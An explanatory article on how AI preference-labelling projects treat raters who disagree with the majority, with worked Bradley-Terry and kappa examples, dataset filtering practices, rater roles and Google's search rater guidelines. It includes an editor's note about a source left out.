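# Justification burdens and conformity pressure among human feedback raters

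## What is an asymmetric justification burden, and why might it matter for AI training?

AI companies pay raters to judge their systems' outputs, then use those judgments to train the systems further. Suppose three raters, working separately, compare two chatbot answers to a user who asks how to tell their father that he has to stop driving. Answer A is a numbered list of steps. Answer B is shorter and begins with the father's feelings. Two raters pick A and the third picks B. The next day, a reviewer messages the third rater to ask for a reason and offer the option to change the choice, but the two raters who picked A get no message.

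The third rater may have skimmed answer A, in which case the message does some good. But the rater may also have had this conversation with a parent and think a list is the wrong way to begin it. In that case, B was an honest answer to the question raters were asked, and the message has made B harder to give than A, because defending B means typing an explanation while switching to A takes one click. If the rater switches, the file will contain three votes for A and no record of the disagreement.

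An asymmetric justification burden is a rule or habit under which raters who disagree with the rest must explain, defend or redo their answers, while raters who agree need not. Whether it matters for AI training depends on what happens to the raters' votes afterwards.

### From three votes to a trained model

The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the project combines their answers (aggregation). Third, engineers use the results to build a reward model, which assigns a score to any output. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

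The data usually consist of pairs: a prompt, the answer a rater preferred, and the answer the rater passed over. To get from pairs to scores, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in full. For two answers to the same prompt it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P depends only on the difference between the scores, which the logistic function on the right-hand side converts to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

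In training, engineers start with the votes and use this formula to look for the scores that make those votes as probable as possible. Each vote adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. Training reduces the total penalty.

For the driving question alone, with two votes for A and one for B, the total penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a two-thirds chance, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.69. With three votes for A, the penalty keeps falling as the lead grows, so no lead is large enough to minimize it. In practice, one reward model is fitted to many thousands of pairs at once, and the other pairs limit how large the lead gets. The vote for B was the only evidence in the data that A was somewhat better rather than plainly better.

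Halpern and colleagues note that prominent deployments often discard that vote anyway, reducing a split to its majority answer before fitting the model and treating the remainder as noise. They show that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, a model fitted to all the individual votes ranks answers by the Borda rule from voting theory, that is, by the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Each minority vote lowers the majority answer's average. If the project takes majority votes first, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins, so a 2–1 win counts as much as a 3–0 win. Under majority voting, then, the third rater's switch from B to A has no effect on this item. The burden would still matter on items where several raters leaned towards B and enough of them chose A to avoid the message that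 the majority changed.

The last step can enlarge small differences. Engineers train the chatbot to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(β(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores and β sets how strongly training favours high ones. If β is 5, for example, a score lead of 0.69, which corresponds to two-thirds of raters preferring A, multiplies the odds by 32, while a lead of 1.39, which corresponds to four-fifths, multiplies them by 1,024.

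### How projects measure agreement

A project can only act on disagreement that it notices, and the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that it can overstate reliability, since raters will sometimes match by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

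κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates p_e by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

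Suppose two raters mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or harmful. Both choose "safe" on 85 and "harmful" on 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater marks five of those "safe". Percent agreement is 90%. Each rater used "safe" 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Suppose the same raters then compare 100 pairs of answers. Both pick the first answer on 45 pairs and the second on 45. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater picks the first answer on five of those. Agreement is still 90%, but p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80.

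*The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement. The safety labels fall below 0.6 and the comparisons reach about 0.8, although the raters disagreed on ten items in each case. Researchers call a low kappa score despite high raw agreement the kappa paradox, and James adds that the thresholds are disputed.

A more basic limitation here is that kappa reflects how often raters differ but not why. A project can raise agreement by giving clearer instructions, or by removing divergent raters or labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, overstates the case when it argues that high agreement scores require such removal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, for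 a dataset that kept only the three closest answers to each item, out of three to five. The paper credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering, but keeping the closest three answers of five will raise agreement whatever the quality of the raters.

### Where the burden can enter

A justification burden is asymmetric when only raters who hold the minority answer have to explain it. In the same project, the burden was symmetric because every rater wrote one or two sentences justifying every choice, so submitting B took as much work as submitting A. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes an older design in which crowd workers justified their answers on items where they disagreed with others. That burden is also symmetric if both sides have to write, because it falls on everyone who judged a contested item.

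A rater can be in the "minority" without having any co-raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or give only a single combined label. When one person judges an item alone, the consensus is whatever the project treats as settled, such as a reviewer's opinion or the preset answer to a test question (a gold item).

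There are four points at which a project can make disagreement costlier than agreement:

- **Choosing raters.** A project may admit only applicants whose trial answers match those of its designers. Applicants who would have dissented then never enter the data at all.
- **Auditing items.** A reviewer takes a second look at submitted answers and can question, change or reject them. The audit is asymmetric if the reviewer opens only the outlying ones.
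- **Settling conflicts.** Somebody has to turn conflicting answers into one label, a step called adjudication. It is asymmetric if the majority answer stands by default and the minority has to argue against it.
- **Deciding pay or removal.** A rater's record of agreement may affect bonuses, access to further work, or a place in the rater pool.

Whether such pressure is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that designers may freely overrule raters hired to apply the designers' own standards, but that agreement checks are inappropriate when raters are there to represent the public.

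A justification burden also differs from silent deletion. A project that drops an outlying answer without telling the rater loses that vote, but it puts no pressure on the rater, who will go on answering honestly. A burden can change what raters answer because they expect to have to justify disagreement, so it can affect even answers that no reviewer ever opens.

### Four links from the burden to the model

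The burden can bias an AI system only if four conditions hold. Projects must impose it, and it must change what raters submit. The answers it removes must include legitimate minority judgments, meaning answers that are correct or that reflect a difference in values or interpretation that the project set out to record. Finally, losing those answers must affect the reward model. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

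Some projects do act on disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier preference dataset, removed the work of raters who consistently had low agreement with others. This does not show how often companies require only dissenters to explain themselves, and outsiders have little information about that. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022.

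*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes crowd workers who see the client as better informed and try to judge as the client would instead of resolving ambiguities themselves. It also cites a figure that 94% of crowd workers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. Munir and colleagues find that the threat of non-payment pushes workers to guess what the client wants. This deference to the client becomes conformity with other raters only if workers assume the client wants the majority answer, and neither source measures how many labels changed as a result.

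*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides evidence on whether disagreements between raters are legitimate. It studies HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labelled posts and highlighted the words that justified the label. The researchers took posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive and compared the highlights of pairs of raters, dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. The average overlap was 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for raters who chose the same label, a difference easily explained by chance. If careless reading had caused the disagreements, overlap should have been clearly lower among raters who chose different labels. Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for most of the disagreements, though some of these raters may still have misapplied the definitions.

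Pressure in one direction can bias the reward model because it does not cancel out as votes accumulate, as random mistakes tend to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shifts in a rater's condition during the work, which could systematically distort labels and carry through into training. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual vote instead of the majority choice, and the models still scored divisive pairs almost as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed. If ordinary reward models obscure disagreement even when trained on all the votes, protecting dissenters will help less than the formula suggests.

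### The case for checking dissenters

Disagreement is an easy way to find errors, and often a very good one. Suppose a question has one right answer out of two, and three raters each independently get it right 90% of the time. An answer picked at random is wrong one time in ten, but one that differs from the other two is wrong nine times in ten. A reviewer with an hour should start with those lone answers. This calculation assumes that a right answer exists, which isn't the case for the question about the father's driving, and that raters err independently.

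Raters do sometimes work carelessly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot. It is less clear whether checks on dissent would catch such raters, since a chatbot's judgments may well match the majority's. Wang and colleagues partly blame limited quality controls for the poor data in the first public preference datasets. Asking for reasons can also improve answers. *Cicero* (2018) describes an earlier system in which crowd workers justified an answer, read a counterargument and then reconsidered, which made their judgments more accurate. But that system routinely asked workers for their reasons, so its success is weak evidence for questioning only the minority.

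*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection. People readily give opinions they do not hold, or make them up on the spot, and some of the dissent that critics want to protect may be of this kind. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is a strong argument for screening raters but a weaker one for screening out dissenters, because the test was whether raters were consistent with themselves. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends such checks because they can reduce spam without discarding minority opinions. A rater who reliably prefers the gentler answer would pass, no matter how often the other two raters pick the list.

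## What do annotation pipelines do when raters disagree?

The first labs to train language models on human preferences described in some detail how they chose raters, but wrote much less about how they handled unpopular answers. Most treated their researchers' judgment as the consensus.

### How the early laboratories chose raters

In its first project of this kind, OpenAI left quality control to Scale AI, a company that supplies raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) mentions test questions for finding good raters and occasional checks against the researchers' own labels. Scale discarded data from raters who did poorly. The remaining raters still matched the researchers on only 44% of items in a sentiment task and 38% in a summarisation task. Raters picked the best of four texts, so guessing would have matched 25% of the time.

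OpenAI supervised the raters itself in its next summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. During the main work, most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers see who disagreed with whom. The researchers showed raters cases of disagreement "to help them improve their labels", held occasional video calls to discuss disputed points, and fired the lowest performers.

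On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true rates may be equal. A rater who disagreed with one researcher could quite often have found another who agreed. Agreement among researchers reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with one another. The paper does not report how much of that came from correcting mistakes and how much from researchers deferring to their colleagues.

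The researchers also tried removing doubtful data, but leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help the reward model, and leaving out labels that raters had given with low confidence made it less accurate. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought one label per comparison, because that produced more data for the same effort.

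*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers'. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking. Researchers had agreed with one another 73% of the time about summaries, so some of them could have fallen below the cutoffs if they agreed no more often on the new tasks.

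OpenAI wanted raters who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups, but judging candidates by the researchers' sense of what is sensitive is in tension with that goal. Even so, the screening did not obviously produce a uniform group. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper does not report whether the two groups judged the same items, so the gap may mean little.

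According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic did not filter raters on agreement. It reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers it had found on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had produced about 80% of the data. It judged them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It banned a small number for very poor work. Raters used their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful". The researchers later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor.

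Coyne treats the two policies as different views of a rater's role. OpenAI wanted raters to apply its researchers' judgment to more items. Anthropic treated raters' answers as evidence, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return on investment as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

Later tests of that hope are hard to interpret. For *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's researchers trained the same base model on several datasets and ran the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The model trained on Anthropic's data scored 73.9%, and the one trained on the heavily filtered HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8%. But the model trained on NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset scored only 66.1%, even though, according to Wang and colleagues, its raters had to pass a training course and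 their work was manually reviewed. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the chatbots that wrote the answers, so the scores are consistent with a large benefit from checking agreement but can't separate it from the effects of these other differences.

*Llama 2* (2023) lists four entry tests that Meta gave candidates. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. The third measured how closely their grading and ranking of answers matched Meta's criteria, and the fourth had them write responses. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, argues that these tests relate to people who write example answers. It is unclear whether the raters who supplied preferences took them. The survey found no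 information about the number of raters or their backgrounds, and no further details in Meta's follow-up work.

### What an entry test selects for

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls agreement with other raters and agreement with experts the two standard criteria for screening. How these criteria affect minority judgments depends heavily on the test items.

*HREF* (2024), a project that measures how well models follow instructions, tested 50 candidates on ten pairs of easily distinguishable answers. Candidates had to get at least nine right, and the project recruited 16 people. Such a test screens out people who aren't reading and depends little on taste, whereas Meta's questions about sensitive topics could also exclude attentive people who hold different views. *HREF*'s second filter is harder to assess. It required an approval rating above 99% on Prolific, the platform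 where it recruited, so rejections from earlier, unrelated projects could exclude a rater regardless of the reason.

Projects can also restrict who rates particular items. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reserved controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts for raters who had extra training in ethics and safety and were affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute. Keeping untrained people away from toxic material is reasonable, but the restriction also meant that raters from a single institution judged the controversial prompts, which are the ones most likely to divide the public.

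The best case for screening on agreement comes from a task with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 30 workers training to judge debates between AI models spent a week answering hard questions and submitting explanations, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers removed those in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others and those whose explanations they had rated low, which left 21. They then checked accuracy, which ranked the workers in much the same order as agreement did.

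That result is useful to anyone who has to pick raters before knowing the right answers, but it does not apply to matters of taste, such as the question about the father's driving.

### Who gets a second look

Most audits that papers describe cover agreeing and dissenting answers alike. In HelpSteer2, at least two people at the vendor reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks, so dissenting raters faced the same reviews as others, at least at this stage.

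*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a batch-by-batch audit. After the vendor reviewed a batch, the researchers sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. They did not demand full agreement because the vendor could not achieve it at a sustainable cost and because aiming for it "risks introducing additional biases from the research team". This puts the pressure on the vendor rather than on any one rater. A vendor that wants its batches accepted has an obvious reason to pass that pressure on to its raters, but the paper does not report whether this one did.

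Sometimes an audit shows that the instructions are at fault. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, the researchers used an outside company with 70 full-time raters. The two sides disagreed about what made an answer harmless, particularly on subjects such as marijuana legalisation and gun control, and about whether an incorrect answer could qualify. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple and changed them, and agreement in quality checks then rose by about 15%. Removing the raters who disagreed might also have raised agreement, but the criteria would still have been too simple.

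*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from a later OpenAI project, reports that a second rater often gave detailed feedback on a first rater's work, and that the first rater could then respond. Replying takes effort, but a review triggered the feedback, and conventional work could be reviewed as easily as unusual work.

Some designs make it harder to disagree than to agree before any reviewer is involved. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from raters producing labels to raters checking labels proposed by a model. Rejecting a plausible suggestion takes much more effort than confirming it, and the research they review finds that workers lean towards confirming. Raters who disagree with the model therefore take on extra work even if nobody asks them for a reason.

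### How projects settle a split

When raters disagree, a project can have someone senior decide. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of AI safety in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual raters marked outputs as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Raters could add a justification in ambiguous cases. This closely resembles requiring outnumbered raters to justify their answers, although the raters were labeling safety rather than giving preferences. The justifications were also optional, and depended on whether the item was ambiguous rather than whether the rater was outnumbered.

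Pipelines can also collect more ratings. HelpSteer2 began with three raters per answer and added two more when the first three differed by more than 2 points on a five-point helpfulness scale. This gave disputed items more scrutiny without asking anything extra of the dissenter. However, the project then kept only the three ratings that agreed most, so the additional ratings could also make an early dissenter an outlier.

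A project can also avoid contested items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that many pairs in its pool gave extremely ambiguous signals. It put objective and less controversial pairs first in the queue and discarded a pair if the rater could not decide between the answers. No rater is overruled under this policy, but the reward model is trained on fewer of the questions on which people would have differed.

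### HelpSteer3-Preference: everyone explains, outliers disappear

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the better documented recent datasets, treated raters evenly while they worked but unevenly afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first was much better) to 3 (the second was much better), with no option for a tie. They gave a short written reason for each choice, and the guidelines also called for a longer explanation of how helpful each answer was.

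The researchers then processed the answers in four steps:

1. They removed any item for which at least one rater had chosen "Neither response is valid".
2. From the remaining items, they kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the rest.
3. They removed the whole item if those three ratings still spanned more than 2 points.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. Items that came out at 0 stayed in the public dataset, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

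The first step lets a single rater remove an item by judging both answers worthless. The second step can discard dissenting ratings. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The average of all five is 0, so the item would have counted as a tie and stayed out of training. But the three closest ratings, 1, 2 and 2, average 1.67, which rounds to 2. The item therefore enters training as a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first, one of them strongly.

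Both of those raters had justified their choices like everyone else, but theirs were the only ratings deleted. The procedure doesn't require anyone to read an outlier's reason before dropping the rating, so it treats a carefully argued −3 the same as a careless one.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the previous dataset in the series, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) prepared a set with one representative justification per item. They chose each justification at random from those of raters whose own preference matched the overall result, so the set leaves out the reasons of raters who disagreed with that result. They also prepared a larger set of 24,698 justifications, averaging 2.71 per item.

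The earlier paper is also unusual in reporting agreement before filtering. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the researchers dropped outlying ratings and items on which raters disagreed widely, and 0.878 after they also removed ties. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference likewise covers only the labels left after filtering, with agreement ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual items to 0.897 for the coding items.

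The researchers filtered out items with wide splits to avoid training on cases where they could not confidently estimate which answer people preferred. They thought a wide split might mean that raters had missed something important, but acknowledged that it might also mean the task was too subjective. The rule removes both kinds of item without distinguishing between them.

The resulting reward models were strong for their time on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to one with a subtle error, even when the worse answer is longer or better formatted. JudgeBench tests whether it can pick out correct answers in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. The reward models all started from the same base model, except the previous best, which the researchers took from other published work.

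| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual items | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English items | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Previous best reward model | 70.1% | 64.3% |

A second type of reward model, which writes a critique before giving its score, scored even higher, with up to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. They also used the English reward model to train a chatbot, whose score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

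Heavy filtering is clearly compatible with a good reward model. It is less clear whether the filtering helped, because the paper compares different datasets and different parts of the same dataset, but does not compare filtered with unfiltered labels. Higher agreement did not consistently go with higher scores. The multilingual items had the lowest kappa but produced the best ordinary reward model on RM-Bench, while the English items did better on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks score models on finding the correct answer, so they would be unlikely to show whether filtering had removed legitimate differences in taste.

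### What disagreement can cost a rater

A project can remove raters as well as individual ratings. HelpSteer2's vendor discarded the work of raters with consistently low agreement and of those it considered "untrusted". Together, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations across all stages. The paper's account of data collection does not give the agreement threshold, the number of people affected, or how many of them were careless rather than merely unusual in their judgments. It also does not report whether they lost access to further work.

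Pay arrangements matter too. A rater on piece rates would lose money by stopping to think about an unpopular answer or defend it. Raters in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project lost no income by stopping to think, because OpenAI paid them by the hour, not by the comparison.

Munir and colleagues make the strongest claim about economic pressure, which is that workers guess what the client wants. They call this performative alignment and place it in the Global South, where, they write, the threat of non-payment forces workers to suppress their own cultural judgment. They add that workers have an incentive to give quick, generic answers, since providing context takes time and earns nothing. Performative alignment is one of the themes into which they grouped findings from 346 papers, selected from 30,897 at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025.

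The review cites three studies for the claim about guessing but does not describe their methods or sample sizes there. One of the three is also its source for an account of South Asian women who annotate in secret on cheap devices because of norms at home, which suggests that the evidence concerns particular working conditions. The claim is plausible, and insecure workers have good reason to behave this way. But a thematic review can show that researchers have reported a pattern without showing how common it is, and "forces" is a strong word for the evidence presented.

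Workers' complaints in the press are mostly about things other than rater disagreement. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays a WIRED report about layoffs at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters reviewed and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre carries an account by contractors who worked through Uber, some on Google projects, describing chaotic scheduling and a lack of training. Neither account links a dismissal to a dissenting label, but they suggest that some raters are in a poor position to argue with a reviewer.

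Raters' formal protections vary by company. Wang and colleagues report that Translated has a documented process for appealing against bad reviews, poor ratings and disciplinary action, and that Scale AI has support staff for pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous concerns. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2024 investigation which found that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. An appeals process could matter a great deal to a rater with a record of low agreement, and more so if the rater could use it to defend the labels themselves. The description of Translated's process does not cover whether raters can do this.

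### Is there a rule that only dissenters must justify themselves?

None of the documents cited here shows such a rule. Where they mention written reasons, the project either asked every rater for reasons or left them optional.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project comes closest in practice to asking raters to justify their disagreements. Its researchers showed raters the cases where they had disagreed with the researchers and sometimes discussed disputed points with them one to one, so a rater who always agreed would have had little to discuss. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes these conversations as training and does not say that raters had to defend an answer or change one they had already submitted. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room, which may have helped some keep to their own judgements and led others to conform.

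Reviewers could habitually question dissenting raters without any paper mentioning it. The vendor might instruct them to do so, or they might do it when they are short of time, and the client who writes the paper may never see either. HelpSteer3-Preference offers a small sign of how much can happen inside a vendor without the client seeing it. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called one only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale might train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgments, though they add that Translated's prompts may have been easier. NVIDIA had commissioned the work and written the guidelines, but its researchers were still guessing how Scale had influenced the answers.

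---

*Note to the editor, not for publication: I left out the Guardian's September 2025 account, including Casilli's comment and Google's reply. The research tool refused the Guardian's page and said not to seek it elsewhere. The only copy supplied is a full reprint on Casilli's site, and the researcher left its use to your decision, which I have not seen. If you clear it, it belongs under "How projects settle a split". Two checks you asked for also remain open: nobody has opened the three studies behind the "Consensus Trap" claim, and nobody has run a dedicated search on vendor send-backs, thresholds and removals.*

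## When is a dissenting judgment worth keeping?

A reviewer of a dissenting answer sees the label and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but has to guess what caused the disagreement. There are at least five possible causes, and only some of them justify changing the answer.

### Five sources of disagreement

The simplest kind of dissenting judgment is a slip. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same chatbot reply twice, giving it 1 on a 100-point scale one time and 47 the other. The reply only repeated the user's message word for word, so the 1 was fair, and the rater probably gave the 47 without reading the reply.

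Raters can also misread an instruction without being careless. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites research on Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" came from differences between English and Spanish. Some Spanish translations covered a slightly different set of objects than the English words, so a worker could apply the Spanish word correctly and still give the wrong label.

Sometimes the item itself is ambiguous. The same paper mentions an image-classification study in which people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", a disagreement that reading the task more carefully would not have settled.

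A dissenting rater may also know something the others don't. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Twitter images in which community members spotted gang-related items that social work graduate students missed despite specific training on gangs. If one community member had rated the images with two of those students, the majority would have missed these items.

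Finally, raters may understand an item in the same way but hold different values. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite earlier research finding that the value people place on free speech is one influence on their judgments of hate speech. Two raters could agree that a post insults a religious group and still disagree about whether to call it hateful.

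Correcting a slip improves the data, but overruling the community member makes it worse. The answer based on the misread instruction also needs correcting, but the translation caused the error, so the next Spanish speaker will probably give the same answer. For ambiguous items and differences in values, the right response depends on what the project was meant to find out.

### What is the rater there to do?

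Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and should answer as the designers would. Under the evidence model, they supply independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent a wider population.

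A conversation that Wang, Díaz and colleagues discuss shows how much depends on the rater's role. A user wishes a chatbot a happy Fourth of July and talks excitedly about letting off fireworks, and the chatbot plays along. Trust and safety experts labelled the conversation unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, though US firework laws vary from state to state. Suppose one rater labels it safe and two others agree with the experts.

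If the company hired its raters to apply its policy, and the policy covers fireworks, the dissenting rater has made an error. The company can correct the label, and under Coyne's extension model it would also remove raters who diverge too much.

If the question is whether the conversation could lead to harm, the dissenting label is evidence about a fact, and it deserves more weight if the dissenting rater knows about fireworks. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check here because the question has a correct answer.

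If the company wants to know what the public considers safe, a dissenting label is one observation among many, and correcting it would bias the result. Coyne advises against using agreement checks or gold items in this case, or reducing the answers to a single yes or no, because the purpose is to measure disagreement.

Under the authority model, the label is a vote, so the company can't change it just because it thinks the rater is wrong. The vote can still lose, because majority rule is the usual way of settling such disagreements. Coyne notes that the losing side has more reason to accept the result if it has other chances to be in the majority, but a group outnumbered on every item has no such chances.

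The authority model also has conditions that most projects don't meet. A single rater has no authority over anyone. Coyne argues that a pool of raters could have authority if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company consented, at least implicitly, to that authority. A pool that a company has screened for agreement with its own researchers would not qualify.

None of this helps much if a project has never decided what role its raters have. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This instruction leaves open whether raters should follow company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the community's understanding, so two careful raters could disagree because they were answering different questions. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement between raters is often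 low, but does not measure the effect.

Coyne's remedy is to give raters different roles on different subjects. A company can decide whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral. It should treat raters as sources of evidence on whether a medication dose is correct and on what a community finds offensive. The case for letting a representative group decide is stronger when the question is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Coyne acknowledges that handing over decisions in this way can blur who is responsible if the system causes harm.

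### Google's search raters as a test case

Google's instructions to the people who rate its search results contain elements of all three roles. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that Google put the number of these raters at about 16,000 in 2023, all employed by outside vendors. The raters work from a 182-page manual and take a test on it before they start.

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) instructs raters to represent people in the locale they evaluate, meaning a particular language and location. Raters should "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale" and not base ratings on their personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views. They should also follow the manual's instructions and examples unless a task indicates otherwise.

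In Coyne's terms, raters who have to leave their own politics and religion out of their ratings mostly supply evidence about other people's preferences, within rules that extend Google's own judgment. They don't have the authority that the word "represent" suggests.

Suppose a rater gives a search result a low score because it features alcohol. If the only reason is the rater's own religious objection, the score is an error under Google's rule. But if the rater knows that most people in the area would find the result unsuitable, and two colleagues who don't know the area well give it a high score, the low score may be the only accurate one.

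The rule is harder to apply where people in a locale disagree. Suppose 70% would accept a result and 30% would find it offensive. If every rater correctly reports the majority view, the ratings will be unanimous and won't show the minority's objection, even if no reviewer has questioned a rater. Asking raters for their own reactions would preserve the split if the rater pool resembled the population. Google reminds raters that users may differ from them in religion, politics and much else, so a rater might reasonably give the 30% some weight, but the instruction to represent "cultural standards" doesn't specify how much.

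Every rater has to set personal views aside, so this requirement is not an asymmetric justification burden. It can still remove some of the judgments that such a burden would remove.

### Is there a pattern to dissent?

Random slips should be scattered across raters and items, while disagreements that come from knowledge or values should cluster. Researchers can look for clusters only if many people judge the same items, which is expensive and therefore rare. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an unusually large example, with more than 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 chatbot conversations.

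Wang, Díaz and colleagues used a part of DICES in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In this part, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The dataset's creators recruited roughly equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. Wang, Díaz and colleagues left out 19 raters whom the creators had flagged for signs of unreliable work, such as answering implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same labels. None of the listed signs involved disagreeing with other raters, so the filter did not target dissenters.

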